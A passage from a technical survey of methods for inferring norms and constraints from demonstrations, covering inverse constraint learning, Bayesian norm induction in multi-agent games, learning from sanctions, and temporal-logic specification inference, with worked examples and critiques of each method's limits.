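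*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) infers constraints that demonstrators satisfy on average rather than every time, so it can infer a prohibition even if demonstrators occasionally violate it. But as with any limit on expected violations, a machine may commit the violations it is allowed wherever they bring the most reward.

Liu and colleagues tested existing methods on one of their robots, using sets of demonstrations in which 20%, 50% or 80% contained violations. The learned policies produced markedly more violations as that share rose. Anwar and colleagues' method was the most robust, but even its performance dropped at 80%. In Hugessen and colleagues' experiments on the same robot, both Anwar and colleagues' method and IRL kept violations near zero at all three levels.

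These results are encouraging, but the researchers created the bad examples by inserting random actions. A learner can average out random errors because they are spread across all situations. People break rules mostly when they have something to gain, so their violations are concentrated in the situations where compliance would have been the best evidence of a rule. If everyone who is late for the bus crosses the lawn, the learner sees compliance only from people who had time to spare.

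### Prohibitions that nothing tested

Even a perfect record of conduct reveals a prohibition only if an unconstrained agent would have broken it. The benchmarks don't expose this limitation because their designers chose constraints that meet this condition. Liu and colleagues set their thresholds by experiment so that a learner without constraints would tend to break them, and in one environment they placed larger rewards on the forbidden side. This is sensible for comparing algorithms, since a constraint that never affects behavior can't distinguish a good algorithm from a bad one. But the reported violation rates therefore apply only to prohibitions that the agent always has an incentive to break.

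The opposite error is to infer a prohibition that is too wide. Suppose cyclists approach a pedestrian crossing at 5 meters per second and can slow down by 5 meters per second every second. They need 2.5 meters to stop, so when someone is on the crossing, no careful cyclist is still at full speed within that distance. A learner may conclude that riding there at full speed is forbidden, when the actual prohibition is against hitting someone. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) makes the general point that such methods recover the set of situations from which failure is unavoidable, and that this set depends on how the demonstrator moves. A cargo bike with brakes half as strong would need 5 meters to stop, so a machine that controlled one and respected the learned limit of 2.5 meters could still hit a pedestrian.

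### What moral prohibitions would require

The experiments concern walls, obstacles, speeds and distances, and their purpose is to make robots safe. None of them tests whether the methods can find a moral prohibition. For that, several more things would have to be true:

- The learner knows what people want apart from the norm, including whatever they enjoy about complying.
- People noticed the forbidden option, could have taken it and stood to gain from it.
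- Most of them complied, and those who didn't were not simply the ones with the most to gain.
- The features available to the learner include what the norm is about, such as whether the owner of the lawn has given permission.
- Something other than conduct shows that the limit is a norm. The expert avoids the lower bridge because of a lion, and a method that only registers avoidance would report the same result if the bridge were sacred ground.

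Some everyday norms come close to meeting these conditions. In a crowded parking lot, for example, the spaces nearest the entrance may be reserved for disabled drivers. Everyone wants a short walk, a free space is easy to see, and nothing prevents a driver from taking it. If drivers without disabilities pass these spaces all day, a learner can reasonably infer a limit. It would still have to find out whether they fear a fine, for example by observing lots where nobody checks, and whether they would object if another of them parked there.

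The method has more trouble with graver norms, even when it reaches the right answer. Suppose a learner assumes that people want money and observes thousands of heirs to large fortunes. Each heir passes up an enormous shortcut every day by not killing a rich relative, so the learner infers a prohibition on murder with near certainty. But most heirs are fond of their relatives and would not want to kill them even if it were allowed. Their affection plays the same role as the view by the lake. A learner that included it in the reward would predict the same conduct from these heirs with or without a prohibition, so it would learn far more about the prohibition from the few heirs who can't stand their rich relatives.

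Such cases are a reason to collect demonstrations from people with different goals. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to kitchen robots, which should not break a plate whether they are making a sandwich or clearing the table.

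## Using many people to separate shared rules from private aims

Commuters in the park might keep to the path for its view of the lake, but that would not explain why dog owners, picnickers and children with a football also stay off the lawn, since each group has a different reason to step onto it. Either every group happens to have its own reason for staying off, or one rule applies to all of them.

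Suppose a learner has watched $K$ groups with different aims, each for long enough that it would have seen someone on the lawn if anyone in the group had wanted to go there. Let $a$ be the chance that a given group has no such wish. If the lawn is open to everyone and the groups' tastes are independent, the chance that they all stay off is $a^K$. If the lawn is off limits and people comply, the chance is 1. The evidence therefore favors a prohibition by a factor of

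$$\frac{1}{a^K}.$$

With $a = 0.5$, evidence from commuters alone favors a prohibition by at most 2 to 1, however long the learner watches, because commuters with a lasting lack of interest would behave the same way as commuters following a rule. Evidence from five groups favors it by 32 to 1, and evidence from ten by about 1,000 to 1. Once the learner has seen many commuters, it learns more from observing one new kind of visitor than from observing ten thousand more commuters.

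### Learning a community's rules from its members

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built a learner that assumes people share norms while pursuing their own interests. Their setting is a Markov game, which is like an MDP except that several agents act at once and each has its own reward function. They add norms, where a norm $\nu$ assigns 1 to an agent's history if it contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't. Each agent $i$ then maximizes

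$$R_i' = R_i - \sum_{\nu} P_i(\nu \mid h)\, C_i(\nu)\, \nu(h),$$

where $R_i$ is its ordinary reward, $P_i(\nu \mid h)$ is its confidence that $\nu$ is in force after history $h$, and $C_i(\nu)$ is the violation cost. The norms take two forms:

- A prohibition consists of a set of actions and a forbidden result. For example, agents may not move onto a square that has apples and belongs to someone else.
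- An obligation consists of a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% polluted must clean it within 20 steps.

A newcomer learns which norms are in force by watching the others. It would be impractical to consider every possible set of norms, since 68 candidates can form about $3 \times 10^{20}$ sets. Oldenburg and Tan therefore update each candidate separately:

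$$P_{t+1}(\nu) \propto P_t(\nu)\,\pi(a \mid h,s,\nu), \qquad \pi(a \mid h,s,\nu) \propto e^{Q^{\nu}(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q^{\nu}(s,a)$ is the future reward that an agent who knows and respects $\nu$ can expect from action $a$.

In the experiments, an apple is worth 1 and breaking a prohibition carries a penalty of 1. An agent next to an apple on a neighbor's land, deciding only whether to take it, would leave it 27% of the time without a rule against taking it and 50% of the time with one. Each apple left alone therefore multiplies the odds of a rule by about 1.9, and ten of them raise the newcomer's confidence from an initial 5% to above 95%, the level at which it begins to obey. Each theft divides the odds by about 1.5, so an occasional theft only slows the newcomer down, whereas a single violation is enough to rule out a constraint in Scobee and Sastry's method.

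In the main experiment, three experienced agents followed five norms, and the newcomer had 300 steps to find them among the 68 candidates. These are averages over 13 runs:

| Steps | Share of the five norms learned | Share of learned norms that were among the five |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25% | 47% |
| 150 | 57% | 43% |
| 225 | 79% | 34% |
| 300 | 83% | 32% |

This is fast, since comparable methods that learn by trial and error need millions of steps. But by the end the newcomer believed in roughly 13 norms, about nine of which the experienced agents had never been given. Some of the extra norms were harmless, such as a duty to clean the river when it is 40% polluted, which follows from the duty to clean it at 30%. Others were mistakes. The cleaner never let the river get more than 55% polluted, so the agents never moved around at that level, and the newcomer inferred that doing so was forbidden.

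The newcomer also made the opposite mistake. Farmers had a duty to pay the cleaner in apples, but they had to chase the cleaner to do it and often failed. The newcomer took these failures as evidence against the duty, and its confidence in the duty averaged only 40% after 300 steps.

The experiment tests the assumption that norms are shared better than it tests the argument from different aims. The agents had different roles and territories, but they all wanted apples equally, and the newcomer's calculation included those wants from the start, so it did not have to infer what each agent wanted.

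Norms could also outlive the agents who started them. When Oldenburg and Tan replaced old agents with new ones that didn't know the norms, a prohibition on overpicking survived even if each agent lived for only 50 steps, but obligations often died out even with lifespans of 600 steps. A newcomer could learn its role's duties only from the one other agent in that role.

In another experiment, three agents started without knowing any norms. Each gave every candidate norm a probability of 5% and complied with a random selection, which it redrew every 15 steps according to its current beliefs. When one agent happened to try out a norm, the others treated this as evidence for it and became more likely to comply too. At first only some of the agents believed in a given norm, but by step 300 all three were confident of the same ones. Many of these were what Oldenburg and Tan call "silly" norms,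 such as not moving while facing east. The only evidence for them came from the agents' own random choices, so machines that learn norms from one another could end up with a rule that no person ever held.

### One expert with several tasks

A learner can also compare one person's conduct across several tasks. Glen Chou and colleagues posed this problem in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), using the example of an autonomous car that must avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going. For their kitchen robot, Kim and colleagues assume that the learner knows the reward $r^i$ for each task $i$ and has demonstrations from an expert policy $\pi_E^i$. The learner looks for one cost function $c$ that applies to all $K$ tasks:

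$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K}\;\max_{\lambda^1,\dots,\lambda^K \ge 0}\;\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[\lambda^i\,\Delta_i(c)-\Delta_i(r^i)\Big],$$

where $\Delta_i(f)$ is how much more of $f$ the learner's policy $\pi^i$ can expect to collect in task $i$ than the expert's policy does. For any proposed $c$, the learner finds the policy $\pi^i$ that earns the most in each task while respecting $c$. It then adjusts $c$ to penalize whatever its own policies do that the expert's don't, and repeats. If the expert walks down a corridor in even one task, a cost that forbids the corridor penalizes the expert too, which counts against it.

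Each task has its own multiplier $\lambda^i$ because the temptation to break the rule differs from task to task. In Hugessen and colleagues' method, the cost could be scaled to include the one multiplier, but a single cost cannot in general be scaled to include several different ones. Kim and colleagues give this as the reason ordinary IRL on the pooled data is not enough.

One test of the method used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze with ten destinations, each a separate task. The robot could pass through the walls but was penalized for each step it spent inside one, and the learner had to work out where the walls were. From demonstrations of only one task, the learner inferred extra walls that would have blocked more than half of the other tasks. Learning a constraint from each task separately and then averaging the ten also failed, perhaps because a corridor that leads to only one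 destination looks like a wall in demonstrations of the other nine tasks. When the learner used all ten tasks together, it approximately recovered the maze.

Recovering a constraint exactly takes far more variety. Kim and colleagues prove that it can be done with as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, provided that each policy is optimal, reaches the limit the constraint sets and is not a mixture of the others. On a grid of 100 cells with four moves, that means 400 policies, each from a different task. The researchers consider this too demanding, so they prove a weaker guarantee. If tasks are drawn at random and the learner has seen enough of them, the constraint it learns will work well on average for new tasks from the same source. This is less reassuring for moral norms, because a prohibition that matters in one task out of a million hardly affects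 the average, however grave the violation would be.

Adding more tasks also doesn't narrow a prohibition that is too wide, like the one inferred from the cyclists. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) explains that even an ideal learner with many tasks still infers the wider prohibition. The wider prohibition suits the paper's purpose of building safety filters for robots.

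With only one expert, a personal dislike can also look like a shared rule. A cook who can't stand the noise of a blender will avoid using one in every recipe, so comparing that cook's recipes would make this look like a kitchen rule. Comparing different cooks would help, as long as the others don't mind the noise.

### Demonstrators who weigh goals differently

When there are many demonstrators, it is often unclear which goals each one is pursuing. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for this case. It takes a set of unlabeled trajectories and assumes that they come from a fixed number of types of people, who weigh the same goals differently but respect the same constraints. The algorithm repeatedly estimates which type produced each trajectory, updates each type's weights, and forbids an unvisited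 state if doing so makes the full set of trajectories sufficiently more probable.

The test was a small grid with grass, rocks and water. Ten trajectories came from a simulated walker that preferred grass and ten from one that preferred rocks, and neither could enter the water. The algorithm recovered each walker's preferred terrain and inferred that the water was forbidden. It also marked as forbidden some dry cells that neither walker had visited. Its average squared error in locating the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a version of the maximum likelihood method and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' neural networks.

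The method handles people with different priorities, but a further comparison suggests that this ability was not why it did so well. Shah and colleagues ran it on 50 sets of demonstrations, once with two types of people and once treating everyone as a single type.

| | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |
| Share of real constraints found | 93.5% | 95.5% |
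| Share of inferred constraints that were real | 85.7% | 86.9% |

These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Treating everyone alike gave about the same error as the main result, so most of the advantage over the older methods must have come from something other than treating people differently.

The test also leaves the central question open, because both simulated walkers were unable to enter water and also disliked it. Their dislike alone would have kept them mostly out of it. A better test would include a walker who loves water but still stays out of it.

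### What reactions add to the record

Other people's reactions can help where avoidance alone is ambiguous. Suppose passersby object to half of all breaches of a real rule but to only one in a hundred harmless acts. If someone steps onto the lawn, an objection favors the existence of a rule by 50 to 1, while no objection favors its absence by about 2 to 1. Reactions also provide evidence about whether people demand compliance from one another, which is the second part of the working definition of a norm and is missing from a record of compliance.

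In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) studied simulated agents that learn from public sanctions. In one game, 16 agents eat berries of three colors. Berries of each color grow faster the more common that color is, so everyone gains if the group plants a single color. But half the agents prefer red, half prefer green, and all would rather eat than plant. They can punish one another with a beam.

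Each agent trains a classifier on a public record of punishments and of occasions when someone could have punished but didn't. The classifier predicts whether the group would disapprove of another agent's behavior. The agent earns a small reward for punishing when the classifier predicts disapproval and loses some reward for punishing otherwise. Groups of these agents usually settled on one color and earned more in total than groups without the classifier, even after subtracting the harm from punishments. In a second game, agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did better than agents without the classifier but worse than those with the public record.

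However, a norm that everyone obeys produces no reactions either. Once punishment had eliminated a behavior, the classifier received no more examples of it. Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop training the classifier after 50 million steps, because otherwise the group's rewards rose early and then fell. They suspect that the classifier may have lost its ability to judge acts that no longer occurred, but they couldn't confirm this.

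*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can learn norms from reactions. It places a model in a simulated setting, such as a café, with a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm. The model has 200 steps to learn the norm, and a red cross appears over anyone who breaks it. In the tests that followed, the best model, Claude Opus 5, completed its errands without a violation in 55.3% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0%, but in 90.7% when told the norm, so its main difficulty was learning the norm rather than following it.

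The models learned most from their own violations, less from those of others, and almost nothing from compliance. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that it had to keep its distance from members of other groups. Other agents made 173 moves that contradicted this belief without being penalized with a red cross, but the model gave it up only after receiving a penalty itself. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

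Li and colleagues also checked whether a model would mistake a habit for a norm. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly and gave all the other agents an unrelated habit that nobody enforced. The model still scored perfectly on six of the eight and never named the habit as the norm.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result. A newcomer joined a debate whose members answered "No response" unless its messages followed a hidden norm, such as including a certain symbol. Individual members also had quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied the quirks along with the norm, and the systems that followed the norm best also copied the most. They kept copying even when messages were limited to 200 words and the quirks included opening with a sonnet. With the best-performing model, accuracy and compliance both fell by more than half.

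The two studies used different models and tasks, so the contrast has several possible explanations. One is that a red cross appears at the moment of the violation, whereas a refusal to answer doesn't indicate which part of a message was at fault. Real disapproval is often more like the refusal.

### Shared habits, fears and mistakes

The calculation for the lawn assumed that the groups' reasons for staying off were independent. But people who want different things may still share a habit of following paved paths, a fear of ticks in the grass, or the mistaken belief that the lawn belongs to a hotel. Let $s$ be the chance that some common cause of this kind keeps everyone off even though no rule does. The factor in favor of a prohibition becomes

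$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)\,a^K}.$$

| Groups that stay off the lawn | Odds if tastes are independent | Odds if $s$ is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 5.9 to 1 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 20 to 1 |

With a 5% chance of a common cause, the evidence can never favor a prohibition by more than 20 to 1, however many groups the learner watches. To exceed that limit, the learner needs a different kind of evidence, one that helps distinguish a prohibition from other causes. A habit usually draws no objection when someone departs from it. A fear of ticks should fade after a dry summer, and people who think the hotel owns the lawn may change their conduct if someone corrects them.

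Fear of other people is harder to tell apart from a norm, because their reactions sustain both. Suppose a gang collects money every week from a baker, a barber and a bookseller. They have different aims, yet all of them pay, and the gang breaks the windows of anyone who refuses. A learner that relies on common conduct and punishment would infer a duty to pay. But the shopkeepers don't demand payment from one another, as they would if paying were a norm, so the learner has to notice who punishes. Vinitsky and colleagues' public record contains that information, but their classifier uses only the circumstances and whether a punishment followed.

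Even a correctly inferred norm may be unjust. Suppose a town keeps members of a religious minority off the benches by the lake. Some of them are old and tired, some have children to feed and some would like to read, but they all stay standing, and other residents object if one of them sits down. An observer who saw people with different aims avoid the benches, and many others object when one of them sat, would correctly infer a norm. The same kind of evidence would support a rule that reserved the benches for people who have trouble standing. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in some games their agents might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms. They count this as an advantage for modeling real societies, which have such norms too. In several of their runs, the group planted mostly blue berries, which no agent preferred.

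A machine meant to behave well needs a way to recognize that people dispute a norm, and assuming that norms are shared makes this harder. Oldenburg and Tan's learner assumes that everyone knows the norms and wants to comply. If a woman from the minority sits on a bench in protest, the learner assigns a slightly lower probability to the existence of the rule against sitting there. It cannot represent her view that the rule exists and is wrong.

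## Inferring norms as temporal logic formulas

Residents of the town by the lake can argue about the rule on benches because they can put it into words. They can't read the rule if a machine has learned it as a neural network. But if the machine has learned it as a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), the rule is $G\,\neg p$, where $p$ means "a member of the minority sits on a bench", and anyone who understands the notation can object to it.

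Oldenburg and Tan's learner also produced readable norms, but it picked them from 68 candidates that the researchers had written. A more ambitious approach is to have the learner build its own formulas from propositions and logical operators.

### From a recording to a formula

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, set out this problem for agents in MDPs and proposed an algorithm. It works as follows:

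1. Propose a formula.
2. Translate the formula into an automaton, a diagram of nodes that keeps track of whatever the formula requires someone to remember.
3. Combine the automaton with the MDP.
4. Calculate how far the demonstrator's conduct departs from the formula.
5. Subtract the same figure for an agent that acts at random.
6. Keep the formulas that do best on this score for their length, alter them, and repeat.

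The strict shop rule makes a convenient example. Under this rule, anyone who picks something up ($p$) must pay for it or put it back ($q$) at the very next step, so the formula is $G(p \rightarrow X q)$. If nobody does both in the same step, the automaton looks like this:

| Current node | After a pick-up | After a payment or return | After anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing owed | Payment due | Nothing owed | Nothing owed |
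| Payment due | Broken | Nothing owed | Broken |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

A sequence of events satisfies the formula if it never leads to the third node. Kasenberg and Scheutz use a deterministic Rabin automaton, which can also handle rules with "eventually". It specifies some nodes that a sequence may visit only finitely often and others that it must keep revisiting.

The product MDP pairs each state of the environment with each node of the automaton. The state "mug in hand", for example, splits into "mug in hand, payment due" and "mug in hand, nothing owed". The pairs record relevant history that a Markovian reward defined only on the environment's states can't take into account.

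A formula is either true or false of a sequence, so a shopper who pays one step late breaks the strict rule just as a thief does. To measure degrees of departure, Kasenberg and Scheutz let the algorithm skip steps. The violation cost of a trajectory $\tau$ is the smallest discounted number of steps that have to go before the formula is true of the rest:

$$\mathrm{Viol}_\varphi(\tau) = \min_{N:\;\tau \setminus N \,\models\, \varphi}\;\sum_{t \in N}\gamma^t,$$

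where $N$ is a set of time steps and $\tau \setminus N$ is the trajectory without them.

Let $\gamma$ be 0.9. A shopper comes in at step 0, picks up a mug at step 1, reads the label at step 2, pays at step 3 and leaves for good. Skipping step 1 removes the pick-up and so the duty to pay, with a penalty of 0.9. Skipping step 2 puts the payment directly after the pick-up, with a penalty of $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The second repair has the smaller penalty, so the violation cost is 0.81.

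If the shopper reads the label for two steps, skipping both has a cost of $0.81 + 0.73 = 1.54$, so skipping the pick-up now has the lower cost, 0.9. The cost then stays at 0.9 however long the shopper reads, although Kasenberg and colleagues describe the measure as one on which a long violation is worse than a short one. Someone who walks out without paying also gets a cost of 0.9. The measure ignores how serious a breach is, so a machine with several norms would also need weights for them.

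A policy has a violation cost too, which is the expected cost when the agent makes the best use of skipping. For state $s$ and node $n$, it satisfies

$$V(s,n) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s,n)\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\min\{\,1+\gamma V(s',n),\;\gamma V(s',n')\,\},$$

where $n'$ is the node that follows $n$ when the agent arrives in $s'$. The first option in the braces skips the new state at a cost of 1 and leaves the automaton where it was. The second counts the state and moves the automaton on. Where no course of action could still satisfy the formula, the cost is fixed at its maximum, $1/(1-\gamma)$.

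Comparing the demonstrator with an agent that acts at random excludes empty formulas. The formula "always true" has a violation cost of zero for both, so its score is zero. A good formula is one that the demonstrator mostly satisfies but a random agent would not.

An LTL formula describes an infinite sequence, but recordings are finite, so Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that the demonstrator acts at random after the recording ends. They concede that this assumption is probably false, but the opposite assumption would credit the demonstrator with compliance that nobody observed.

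The search uses genetic programming, which combines parts of promising formulas and makes random changes. Each run had 100 formulas at a time and lasted 50 generations, so it examined roughly 5,000 formulas, all of the form $G\,\varphi$. The algorithm returns every formula that no other formula beats on both score and length, and a designer has to decide how much added accuracy justifies an extra symbol.

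### A rare success and a dirty room

The first test, SlimChance, has one good state and one bad state. An agent that tries to reach the good state succeeds 1% of the time, and an agent that doesn't try never succeeds. The demonstrator's rule was $G\,\text{good}$, so it tried at every step. In three recordings of ten steps each, it reached the good state once.

Kasenberg and Scheutz scored formulas in two ways. One, the state-based score, depends only on what happened. With this score, the only result in 18 of 20 runs was the formula "always false", which no conduct can satisfy. The true rule appeared in the other two runs. The two formulas had the same score and length, so the algorithm could not rank the true one higher.

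The action-based score uses the expected violation cost of a policy that chooses among the actions the demonstrator took in each state of the product MDP. With this score, the true rule was among the results in all 20 runs. Scoring actions matters for moral learning because people often judge a rescuer by the attempt. A learner that recorded only outcomes would treat a doctor who always tries a treatment that rarely works much like one who never tries it.

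Even so, the true rule did not have the best action-based score. It scored −0.46 (lower is better), while "good now or at the next step" scored −0.94. The weaker rule does better because one success satisfies it at two moments, so trying makes about twice as much difference. The true rule was kept because shorter rules are also favored, and the true rule has two symbols while the weaker one has five.

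In the second test, CleaningWorld, a vacuum robot has to clean a room without running out of battery. The demonstrator's rule was $G((X\,\text{vacuum})\;U\;\text{roomClean})$, or roughly "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". The demonstrator vacuumed, stopped twice to recharge, and had reduced five units of dirt to one when the recording ended. CleaningWorld is deterministic, so the three recordings were identical.

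| Formula | Meaning | State-based score | Action-based score | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $G\,\text{roomClean}$ | The room is always clean | −208.7 | −72.7 | 2 |
| $G\,F\,\text{roomClean}$ | The room always gets clean eventually | −216.9 | −75.2 | 3 |
| $G((X\,\text{vacuum})\;U\;\text{roomClean})$ | The demonstrator's rule | −215.8 | −75.1 | 5 |

The search returned the first two formulas in every run, whichever score it used. It never returned the demonstrator's own rule, which it generated but discarded because $G\,F\,\text{roomClean}$ is shorter and scores better.

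Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that the simpler formulas describe the robot better, since they lead to the same conduct. They do in this room, but a duty to keep vacuuming differs from a goal of having a clean room. If a person came in and started to mop, a robot with the goal could wait, while a robot with the duty would have to keep vacuuming. The learner has replaced a rule about what to do with a rule about how things should turn out, and that difference matters a good deal to defenders of side constraints.

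The success of "the room is always clean" is also odd, because the room was dirty at every moment of every recording. A robot acting at random is likely to drain its battery and leave the room dirty permanently, so the demonstrator looks compliant by comparison.

CleaningWorld has only 77 states and five actions, yet a run took just over five hours with the state-based score and about nine with the action-based one. The computation in each round grows with the square of the number of states, so a world with ten times as many states would need about a hundred times as much computation per round. Kasenberg and Scheutz call the method "certainly intractable" for much larger problems.

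Neither test needed temporal logic. As Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge, a reward for being in the good state expresses the first task, and a reward for a clean room expresses the second. IRL might well have found both rewards, and done so faster. The tests therefore show that norm inference can work in very small worlds, but they don't show that it does better than IRL.

### Finding norms where there are none

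The consent norm would have been a better test, since standard IRL failed on it. But Kasenberg and colleagues ran only IRL on it. They wrote that norm inference could find the norm "in principle" but would take a long time in practice.

The length of the formula explains why. By the 2017 measure, the consent norm has 15 symbols, while the longest formulas reported from the two tests have five. With three propositions and eight operators, there are 624 ways to fill in the four symbols after the initial $G$ of a five-symbol formula, and about 2.7 trillion ways to fill in the 14 symbols after the $G$ of the consent norm. Many of these formulas are equivalent, but a search that examines 5,000 would still be unlikely to find the norm.

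Kasenberg and colleagues ran norm inference on demonstrators that had no norms. They created 50 grid worlds of 16 cells and gave each cell a random reward. A move went in the intended direction 80% of the time. The demonstrator maximized its reward for 30 trajectories of 30 steps, and the learner inferred formulas built from propositions such as "the agent is in this cell". A planner then followed each inferred formula, and in many cases its reward was close to the demonstrator's.

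They use this result in what they call a "normative wager". IRL cannot represent some norms, whereas norm inference can often imitate an agent that has only rewards, so norm inference looks like the safer choice. They compare this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict a thing's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims, whether or not it does.

That is a good argument if the purpose is prediction, but the same result is a reason for caution if the purpose is learning morals. If an agent likes one corner of the grid, the learner infers something like "always be in that corner", and the formula doesn't show that this is a preference rather than a norm. The learner would also infer a rule from restaurant customers who simply prefer the table by the window.

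### Scoring a rule against chance

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, also infer yes-or-no rules but score them differently. Let $a$ be the share of demonstrations that satisfy a rule, and $b$ the chance that random actions would satisfy it. If all rules are equally likely beforehand, the logarithm of a rule's probability after $N$ demonstrations is, up to a constant,

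$$N\left[\,a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}\,\right],$$

provided that $a$ is at least as large as $b$. Rules that the demonstrators satisfy less often than chance get a probability of zero.

A rule that is always true has $a = b = 1$ and scores zero. If ten demonstrations all satisfy a rule that random conduct satisfies 10% of the time, the bracket is 2.3. If nine of the ten satisfy a stricter rule that random conduct satisfies 1% of the time, the bracket is 3.8. The stricter rule is favored by about 4 million to 1 despite the violation. Tolerating violations is an advantage over Scobee and Sastry's method of constraint inference, in which a single violation eliminates a rule.

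This method and Kasenberg and Scheutz's share a weakness. Both compare the demonstrator with an agent that acts at random, and people's goals distinguish them from such an agent at least as much as their norms do. Suppose someone wandering through the park at random would reach the bus stop in 1% of walks and stay off the lawn in 30%, while ten recorded walkers all do both. The bracket is 4.6 for "reach the bus stop" and 1.2 for "stay off the lawn". A rule that requires both may score higher still, but it doesn't identify which part is the walkers' goal and which is the norm. Constraint inference avoids this confusion by taking the goal as known.

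Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues make a good case against reward functions. In one of their grids, a robot has to reach a charging tile without touching lava. They used inverse reinforcement learning to learn a reward function from demonstrations, and a robot that maximized it avoided the lava and recharged. After they removed one charging tile, a robot maximizing the same reward function went through the lava. The rule "reach a charger and never touch lava" needs no adjustment when a tile is removed. Such rules are also easy to combine, since a robot given two rules must satisfy both, while the effect of adding two rewards depends on their scales.

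They also criticize Kasenberg and Scheutz's algorithm for being slow even with two states and two actions. Their own score needs only the two probabilities, which they can estimate without following the whole history through an automaton. But the score only works for rules that can be checked within a fixed number of steps, as Kasenberg and colleagues point out. "Pay before closing time" qualifies if closing time is a known number of steps away, but "pay eventually" does not.

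The likelihood is an approximation when actions have uncertain results. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) adapts the approach to maximum causal entropy, the variant of IRL that Gleave and Toyer recommend for such cases. Calculating this directly takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. The paper reduces this to polynomial time by storing the possible histories in a compressed form called a binary decision diagram.

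### Filling in templates

Another way to shorten the search is to restrict the shape of the rule. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, use the example of a robot that learns to set a dinner table by watching people do it. They build every candidate from three kinds of clause:

- Something must hold throughout, as when the robot must never collide with anything: $G\,\tau$.
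- A subtask must happen eventually if a condition holds at the start. If the menu includes dessert, there must be a dessert spoon on the table: $\pi \rightarrow F\,\omega$.
- One subtask must not happen before another, as when the dinner plate has to be down before the small plate goes on top of it: $\pi \rightarrow (\neg\omega_2\;U\;\omega_1)$.

The learner infers which clauses apply and returns a probability distribution over formulas, so several rules can remain plausible after a few demonstrations. In an artificial task and a real table-setting task, the inferred rules were more than 90% similar to the true ones.

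An extended version, *Supervised Bayesian specification inference from demonstrations* (2023), can also learn from examples labeled unacceptable. In air combat exercises with many friendly and hostile aircraft, its classifications of missions as successful or unsuccessful agreed well with those of an expert who acted as commander.

Setting a table is closer to ordinary social norms than most tests in this field, and the result suggests that templates work well when a task has a start, an end and a known list of parts. But the conditions in the last two kinds of clause refer to the start of the task, so the template can't represent a guest who orders dessert halfway through the meal or a patient who withdraws consent. A designer could add "the robot is acting on the latest signal" to the list of things that must always hold, but that proposition already contains the norm the method is supposed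 to infer.

### Rules from compliant conduct alone

Most algorithms that learn LTL formulas need examples of both acceptable and unacceptable sequences. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, a survey by Neider and Roy (2025), compares 13 of them, and only two work from acceptable examples alone. Those two are the most relevant to serious moral prohibitions, because recordings of people breaking them are rare.

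One of the two is by Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*. The shortest formula that fits the examples is always "true", and the most specific one permits only the examples themselves. Roy and colleagues avoid both extremes by setting a limit on length and looking for a formula that

- is true of every example,
- is no longer than the limit, and
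- is as specific as possible, meaning that no other formula within the limit fits the examples and permits only some of the sequences that this one permits.

Their algorithm starts with the formula "true" and looks for a stricter one that still fits. Where necessary, it constructs a sequence that one candidate permits and another forbids, and uses it as an artificial negative example. It stops when it can't find a stricter formula. Unlike Kasenberg and Scheutz's method, it doesn't need a model of how the environment works.

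They tested two versions on 12 patterns common in software specifications, with 10,000 compliant sequences for each. The better version found a formula at least as strict as the original in five cases, and the other did so in three. In the remaining cases, the inferred formula allowed something the original forbade. To save time, the better version compared formulas only on short sequences, so it could miss stricter formulas.

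A learner can succeed on this measure without finding the right norm, because its formula can be stricter than the original. Suppose that all the recorded shoppers bought something. "Everyone eventually pays" is shorter and more specific than "everyone who picks something up eventually pays", so the learner would choose it, and people would be forbidden to look around and leave. Choosing the most specific formula is a form of residual prohibition, and the limit on length determines how far that prohibition extends. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still subject to the limits Gold proved on learning from positive examples.

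A further test used records of a simulated drone. One inferred formula is "a change in yaw angle is always accompanied by a change in roll angle". Yaw is the direction in which the drone points and roll is its sideways tilt, so the formula probably reflects how the drone turns. It has the same form as a rule of conduct, and nothing in the records distinguishes such a rule from a fact about how the drone moves.

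### How hard the search is

In the standard version of the problem, a learner is given acceptable and unacceptable sequences and looks for the shortest formula that separates them. This problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

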